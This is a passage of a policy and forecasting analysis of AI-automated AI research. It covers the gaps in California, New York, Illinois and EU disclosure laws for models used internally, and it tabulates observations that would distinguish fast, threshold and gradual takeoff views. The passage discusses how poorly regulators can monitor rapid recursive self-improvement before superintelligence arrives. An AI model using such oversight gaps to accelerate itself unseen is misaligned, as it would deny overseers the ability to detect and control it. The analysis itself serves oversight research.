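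Officials don't see much either, since they get summaries instead of test results and can't check them independently. Companies must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house, but the law doesn't define that word. Each company also decides which changes to a model are big enough to require a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and adjusts every day in February. By March it could be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to report.

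New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly the same rules on internal use. It allows 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident and requires large developers to register with the state, so officials will at least know which companies to ask. At ten times today's pace, companies would make five months' worth of progress in 15 days, one month's worth in 72 hours, and 30 months' worth between quarterly summaries.

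Kwon and Casper wrote in January, before Illinois passed its law. Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam in *United States*. The audits should help with the lack of checking, but once a year is too seldom to keep up with a fast takeoff. Connecticut has passed a narrower law that covers internal reporting of risks and protects whistleblowers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

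Whistleblowers could provide information faster than any of these reports. California protects employees who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. But the legislature dropped contractors from the bill's protections, and Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protection in New York's act. An engineer who knows that research has suddenly become five times as fast may not have seen anything illegal or anything that counts as an incident.

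The European Union's AI Act may cover models that a company never sells, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the law. Kwon and Casper reach a similar conclusion, because the act applies to systems a company puts into service for its own use. The act's exemption for scientific research shouldn't cover the use of AI to develop commercial models. But European officials get detailed reports only when a company puts a model on the market. Otherwise, they mostly see a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents. Toner and colleagues add that the act may not cover models that a company uses only outside the EU.

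Companies have also made voluntary promises. In September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which according to the Associated Press covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these measures requires companies to tell the public how fast their research is going. After Amodei called for outside evaluators with permanent access to AI companies, Anthropic committed to having them and Altman said OpenAI would too. Such evaluators could see what METR saw without waiting for an invitation, though a company could still withdraw its promise or redact what the evaluators publish.

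Some safeguards operate entirely inside companies. OpenAI says Astra had to pass an evaluation of whether it behaves as intended before it could be used more widely within the company. Such an evaluation could stop a dangerous model from spreading through the company, but it doesn't require OpenAI to tell anyone how good the model is at research.

### Whether any rule covers research automation

None of these laws requires a company to report how much of its research AI does or how fast that research is progressing. A summary for California's officials might mention research automation if the company had assessed it as a catastrophic risk. Toner and colleagues found in January that the new transparency rules did little to reveal research automation, and the problem remains. In November, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and several co-authors (2026), listed recursive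 self-improvement among the challenges that California still needs to address.

The most direct proposal, published in August by Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require developers to report on research automation every quarter and whenever there was a material change. The government would receive the reports confidentially and publish a yearly summary. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) described the plan in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* as a way to give Washington a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. A duty to report material changes at once could greatly shorten the delay, but only if the rules clearly defined "material".

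Other federal proposals are less specific about research. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June, would adopt transparency rules similar to California's and New York's. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Under that draft, developers would publish reports on new models, and outside evaluators would have to tell the Department of Commerce about certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. The summary lists no duties concerning research automation.

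A practical objection to all such rules is that nobody has agreed what to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised an OpenAI plan for federal regulation because it relied on metrics for recursive self-improvement that don't yet exist. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that existing measures mostly show automation after it has happened. Anthropic publishes some of these measures but hasn't said what levels would make it limit its use of AI in research. An official who learned that Claude led 60 per cent of the work, more than double the August figure, still wouldn't know whether to act.

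Strict rules might also reduce what officials learn informally. Some people with government experience at CSET's workshop said companies had been willing to share information with agencies. If disclosure became a legal duty, a company's lawyers might want to check everything before it was shared. This is a reason to write the rules carefully, but only a weak argument against having them, since companies can end voluntary sharing at any time.

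By late November, none of the federal bills had become law. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* argues that the midterm elections improved the bills' chances. It cites signs that large majorities in both parties might support mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protections. But President Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. Incident reporting would have brought quicker news of an event like the Medicare access, but it wouldn't reveal a sudden acceleration in research that caused no incident.

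Governments could learn something without waiting for new laws. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) noted that the American and British AI institutes tested models only before public release and had no way to track those in internal use. It suggested testing internal models continuously and interviewing or surveying companies' technical staff. Interviews are much cheaper and don't require anyone to agree on a metric first. If officials asked the same few dozen researchers every month how long their projects were taking, they could notice a sudden change in the answers within weeks.

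## Which future observations would tell the views apart

To learn how a takeoff would go, officials would need observations that the rival views predict differently. Few of the figures that AI companies publish today are of this kind. Officials might learn from monthly interviews that research had suddenly sped up, but they couldn't tell from the answers whether better AI, extra chips or extra staff had caused it.

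The table lists eleven candidate observations. "Strong" means the result would be at least four times as likely under one view as under another, enough to move someone from 50 to 80 per cent confidence. "Moderate" means two to four times as likely, and "weak" means less than twice. These ratings are rough judgements. The column on gradual views mostly gives the expectations of Lambert and Naam, because Christiano agrees with the steep view about nearly everything before full automation.

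| Observation | Steep fast view | Threshold view | Gradual views | How strongly it discriminates | When it would come | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress speeds up while staff and chips grow no faster | Yes, and increasingly | Only after the threshold | Short spurts that fade | Moderate, or strong if it lasts beyond full automation | Starts before takeoff, clearest during it | Companies and their auditors |
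| Algorithmic progress holds up when chip growth slows | Yes | No early prediction | No, it slows too | Strong | Possibly before | Companies, and outsiders roughly |
| Research effort gained per ECI point keeps rising over successive models | Yes, past about 15 per cent | May stay low, then leap | Rises, then levels off | Moderate | Before | Companies |
| New human tasks keep appearing as AI takes over old ones | For a while | Until the threshold | Indefinitely | Moderate | Before and during | Companies |
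| In a randomised trial, extra AI labour on fixed chips greatly raises output | Yes | Not from numbers alone | No | Strong between steep and gradual | Before | The company that runs it |
| AI-directed research programmes succeed without people | Soon, in steps | All at once | Late and unevenly | Weak on speed, moderate on a threshold | Shortly before | Companies first |
| Narrow gains spread to untrained fields | Probably | Suddenly and widely | Slowly, field by field | Moderate | Before and during | Anyone who can test the models |
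| Laboratories with few chips keep making major discoveries | Yes | No early prediction | Rarely | Moderate | Before | The public, with a delay |
| One model fails at most research tasks and the next does them all | Unlikely | Expected at the threshold | Unlikely | Strong | As takeoff begins | Companies |
| A year passes after full automation without a leap | Unlikely | Possible | Expected | Strong | After full automation | Companies |
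| World output doubles over four years before it doubles in one | Less likely | Very unlikely | Christiano expects it | Strong | Takes four years | Everyone |

### Comparing progress with what went into it

The steep view depends on AI making research more productive, so the most direct test is whether algorithmic progress speeds up when staff and chips grow no faster than before. Cunningham and colleagues calculate growth in research effort as the average growth rate of staff, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, weighted by each one's share of spending.

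If the compute for running AI makes up a tenth of a company's research spending and grows thirtyfold in a year while the other inputs triple, research effort grows about 3.8-fold. A rise in algorithmic progress from threefold to fourfold a year might then reflect only the extra AI labour the company had paid for. A rise to ninefold would suggest that each unit of effort was achieving much more, either because AI had become a better researcher or because someone had made an unusually good discovery.

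Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation today. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what companies spend on running AI for research. Staff figures mix researchers with other employees, and estimates of experimental compute cover only a few developers. Estimates of algorithmic progress are also hard to update, because little information exists about the training compute of models released since 2024. The economists ask companies to publish training compute, spending on each input over time, and staff numbers split by seniority and between researchers and engineers. They also want to know what share of technical advances AI produces.

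Public capability scores can't replace these data. Epoch AI fitted several curves, including a steady trend and one that accelerates without limit, to four measures of AI capability, then tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. The method is good for detecting a speed-up, but it doesn't compare the speed-up with the inputs behind it.

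Even with perfect data on inputs, a temporary spurt could look like the start of an explosion, so it would help to know which algorithms were improving. If a piece of low-level code runs at half its theoretical maximum speed, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work where checking an idea takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing new kinds of model. All three views are compatible with rapid falls in running costs. A steady flow of better model designs from AI would surprise a gradualist much more.

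A slowdown in chip growth would provide a natural experiment. The online post *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* grades possible observations as strong, medium or weak evidence, and lists continued acceleration after the chip supply nears its limits as strong.

Suppose chip growth falls from threefold to 1.5-fold a year while the number of researchers keeps tripling. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill guessed, effort would then grow only 1.9-fold a year, and with a return to research of 1, growth in algorithmic efficiency should slow towards the same rate. To keep efficiency tripling, AI would have to make research labour grow twelvefold a year instead of threefold. If efficiency growth didn't slow, that would be good evidence that AI was adding a great deal to research labour.

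Chips might become scarce for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A shortage would be a much less clean experiment if investors had cut spending because AI disappointed them, since the disappointment would explain both slowdowns.

The gain in research effort per ECI point is easier to track from one model to the next. It has averaged about 9 per cent, while Cunningham and colleagues' calibration requires 15 per cent for a self-sustaining acceleration. A model that scored five points higher than its predecessor would raise research effort about 1.5-fold at 9 per cent per point and twofold at 15 per cent. Staff surveys are too imprecise to distinguish a 1.5-fold increase from a twofold one.

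The economists would prefer a trial that measured how much researchers gain from a more capable model. METR has tried a cheaper method, analysing 5,305 records of its technical staff working with Claude Code to see whether such records could replace trials for estimating uplift. Better measurements would favour the steep view only if several models in a row exceeded the 15 per cent mark, because gradualists also expect the figure to rise until limits on people or chips slow research.

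### Trials, and laboratories with few chips

The randomised trial described earlier, which gives teams extra AI labour but a fixed stock of chips, could test the steep view against Naam's before any takeoff. If teams with a hundred times the labour achieved ten times as much, that would be strong evidence against his claim that the loop is far too weak. If they achieved only twice as much, Eth and Davidson would have to explain why millions of automated researchers would do better. No company has published such a trial.

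Until one does, the best substitute is evidence from laboratories with few chips. The forum post counts it as medium evidence for the steep view if companies keep making up for a shortage of compute with talent, as it says Anthropic has in recent years. Continued discoveries by universities, or by Chinese companies under effective export restrictions, would be strong evidence that useful experiments need little compute. Muon, the training method from the NanoGPT contest, is already one example. But larger companies may have made some of these discoveries earlier and kept them secret, in which case the small laboratories were only catching up.

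The same author rates large uplifts from automated coding as weaker evidence, because after full automation AI's taste in choosing research, not its programming skill, is likely to limit progress. That is a good reason to discount much of what the companies report.

### Work that people keep doing

Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether people keep having to take on new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones. How long each new job lasts would tell us more than whether new jobs appear, since all sides expect some to. Suppose checking AI's code occupies people for 18 months before AI takes it over, the next new job lasts nine months, and the one after that lasts four and a half. If that pattern continued, people would run out of jobs about three years after they started checking code, whereas if each new job lasted 18 months, they would remain necessary indefinitely.

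*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that records how researchers divide their time, which could show such jobs appearing and disappearing. Companies would have to overcome privacy objections to use it. The paper also proposes trials that compare people alone, AI alone and mixed teams on identical research tasks. If AI alone did as well as the mixed teams, people would no longer be adding anything to those tasks. The results would depend heavily on the choice of tasks, because long, vague projects favour collaboration and well-defined work that divides easily favours AI.

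Other records would show how far companies trust AI. Chan and colleagues want companies to list what AI may do without human approval, and to survey staff about AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as which training runs to start. Toner and colleagues would compare how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI and by people. This comparison could prove Lambert wrong about how far companies will trust AI with their chips. It could also mislead, because competition might push a company to trust AI before the AI's judgement is good enough.

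AI-directed research programmes would be the clearest sign that full automation was close. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described steps in companies' adoption of AI and placed Anthropic on step 3, "pushing toward 4". At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands run while people set the goals and deal with exceptions. If research run this way kept producing results as good as before, Lambert's doubts about AI managers would look much weaker. We would still not know whether progress would then accelerate or fizzle, because Naam also expects AI to do all of its own research eventually.

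### Whether gains spread

Toner and colleagues propose measuring three things as AI takes over more research:

- whether AI needs less data to learn a new task
- how useful training in simulation proves in the real world
- how well automated data collection works

Reed's case for a long delay would be much weaker if three successive generations of AI, all trained mainly on coding and mathematics, needed 10,000, then 3,000, then 1,000 examples to learn insurance work. If each generation still needed 10,000, he would look right, however quickly the models improved at AI research.

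Few of the necessary tests exist. Toner and colleagues consider it especially valuable to measure how well AI handles "messy" tasks, which have vague goals or depend on other people, and how well it learns new skills while it works. They mark neither as easy to measure now. The closest measure they consider both easy and valuable is the length of task that AI can complete, which has the limits already described. Even with a strong feedback loop, Cunningham and colleagues would expect spectacular results in mathematics alongside slow progress in messier fields, so results in mathematics don't help much to tell the views apart either.

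If AI ability spread slowly from one field to another, that would count against Yudkowsky's view more than against Eth and Davidson's. A software intelligence explosion could still happen if AI became extraordinarily good at AI research but stayed mediocre at other work, such as insurance, though it would change the world much more slowly.

### Forecasts that people can score

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight AI experts and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records on general forecasting questions, estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed. The experts' median estimate was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent.

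The forecast comes true if, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute grows by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The last period that could qualify starts in January 2027. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, which together imply that effective compute has grown at least twelvefold a year. Three years of that growth in one year would be more than 1,700-fold. On their calibration, the ECI would have to rise by nearly 50 points a year, compared with about 15 now. The forecast could fail even if a steep takeoff happens in the 2030s.

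People could also disagree about how to score it. The definition relies on a hypothetical expert panel to judge when two models are equally capable, and a surge in chip building could count towards the total, although the forecasters thought that unlikely.

METR also asked the forecasters what would change their minds. If AI beat human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the median probability they gave to the threefold acceleration was 20.5 per cent among experts and 18 per cent among superforecasters. The superforecasters' answers imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 in favour of the acceleration, while the experts' imply a ratio of about 1. Neither group thought that scores above the human level on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would be very informative, because many already expected such scores by 2027. These medians come from very few people, and some of their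 estimates differed by several orders of magnitude.

The two groups disagreed much more about the effects of an acceleration. The experts' median probability for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, was over 18 per cent, while the superforecasters' was under 0.5 per cent. Asking them to assume that progress had sped up threefold, or even tenfold, didn't close the gap. So even if both groups accepted that progress had accelerated, they might still disagree about the effects.

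Anthropic uses a different marker, a sustained doubling of its overall pace because of AI. The company was well short of this in April, but METR's October assessment implies a range wide enough that it might have reached it since. Anyone judging this would have to decide how long the doubling must last and estimate how fast the company would have moved without AI. Reaching the marker would provide little evidence about takeoff speed, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace.

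The AI Futures Project offers more precise markers, namely Kokotajlo's path for coding uplift and a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Kwa's simpler version of the group's model, which METR published in February, predicts that AI will do 99 per cent of AI research by about 2032. By the end of 2028 we should have a good idea which forecast was better, but both concern the date of these milestones rather than the speed of takeoff.

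The time between milestones would test speed more directly. If a company reached the Automated Coder milestone in 2027 and still depended on human researchers in 2030, the steep view would be much less plausible. If the company stopped needing them within three months, Lambert's and Naam's positions would be much harder to defend.

Forecasters also need to commit to one version of their model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the AI Futures Project's median date for full coding automation moved by roughly three to five years after the group published *AI 2027*, more because of improvements to the model than because of new evidence. The group was right to improve its model, but critics can't score a forecast that changes before its date arrives.

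However, a researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that the more concrete a red line becomes, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion it should warn about. METR's forecast has this problem. It specifies exactly how much effective compute must grow, but that growth could happen without a feedback loop, and a feedback loop could begin without causing that much growth by 2029.

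### The timing problem

Most of the strongest observations in the table would come late. Toner and colleagues warn that we may see little evidence about AI's ability to set research strategy until shortly before full automation. They suggest timing AI's progress from engineering to running experiments to proposing ideas. If each step took half as long as the one before, the last could arrive within months. But to time the steps, people would have to agree on when AI had mastered each one.

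Feedback that has only just become strong enough to amplify itself would also be hard to see. In Burtsev's model, a small gain in research ability then grows each year at a rate of about:

h(R − 1) / (1 + hRτ)

R is the reproduction number, τ is the time in years before a gain returns as better research, and h is the rate at which research gets harder. If research effort must triple each year just to keep progress steady, h is about 1.1. At that h, if R is 1.06 and τ is half a year, the gain grows by about 4 per cent a year and takes around 17 years to double. No available measure of AI progress could detect growth that slow.

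Burtsev thinks people might still detect a change before the most visible phase by re-estimating the terms in his formulas for each new generation of AI. Three generations at six months each would take 18 months. In the imagined scenario described earlier, superintelligence arrives four months after full automation, before the company could finish even one six-month generation.

Outside reviews have the same difficulty. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic and had a year of models to compare, but its estimate of the acceleration still covered a wide range. A review of the same length that began on the day of full automation would take more than half of the four months.

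The forum post's author, writing in January 2026, expected some evidence about a software-only takeoff within a year and "reasonably decisive evidence by 2030". That may be soon enough to help people prepare if Erdil is right about full automation in 2040, but most of the evidence would arrive too late if Kokotajlo is right about superintelligence in 2027.

Companies could avoid some of the delay by collecting baselines now. A company that ran the labour trial on today's agents could repeat it with each new model and notice a change within weeks. If it waited until research seemed to be speeding up, it would have nothing to compare the first result with.

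### Why the threshold view has few early tests

Yudkowsky doesn't know what level of ability his threshold lies at or what signs would precede it, so results below it reveal little. The commenter on the forum post who thought AI might scale up an ability that people never could similarly concluded that an AI able to replace human workers without setting off an explosion would show only that its own level of ability wasn't enough.

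The probability of a threshold should still fall with each such result, but slowly. Suppose somebody gives a 70 per cent chance that a threshold lies within the next ten years' worth of progress at today's pace, with each year equally likely, and a 30 per cent chance that there is none. Their probability of a threshold should fall to 62 per cent after three years' worth of progress without a leap, 54 per cent after five, and 32 per cent after eight. The commenter adds that AI companies could have bought vastly more chips by the time the probability was low, so a later explosion might not clearly be due to software alone.

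Some results should lower confidence in the threshold view faster. Mythos Preview is so good at optimising code that it has arguably passed the bottom of the range of ability where Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion to start. No explosion followed, which should count slightly against his view. The top of his range is an AI equivalent of von Neumann. AI would have passed that too if it matched the best human researchers at every step of AI research and thousands of fast copies worked for a year without a leap in ability. That would be strong evidence against the threshold view.

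His claim that self-improving systems either stall or explode can also be tested. METR's NanoGPT agents fit the claim so far, because their progress roughly stopped. Agents that kept making slow, steady progress for years without human help would not fit it.

Yudkowsky also expects, though less confidently, that a leading project's small head start will become an enormous gap. That prediction would have failed if three companies automated their research within a few months of one another and remained close for the next two years.
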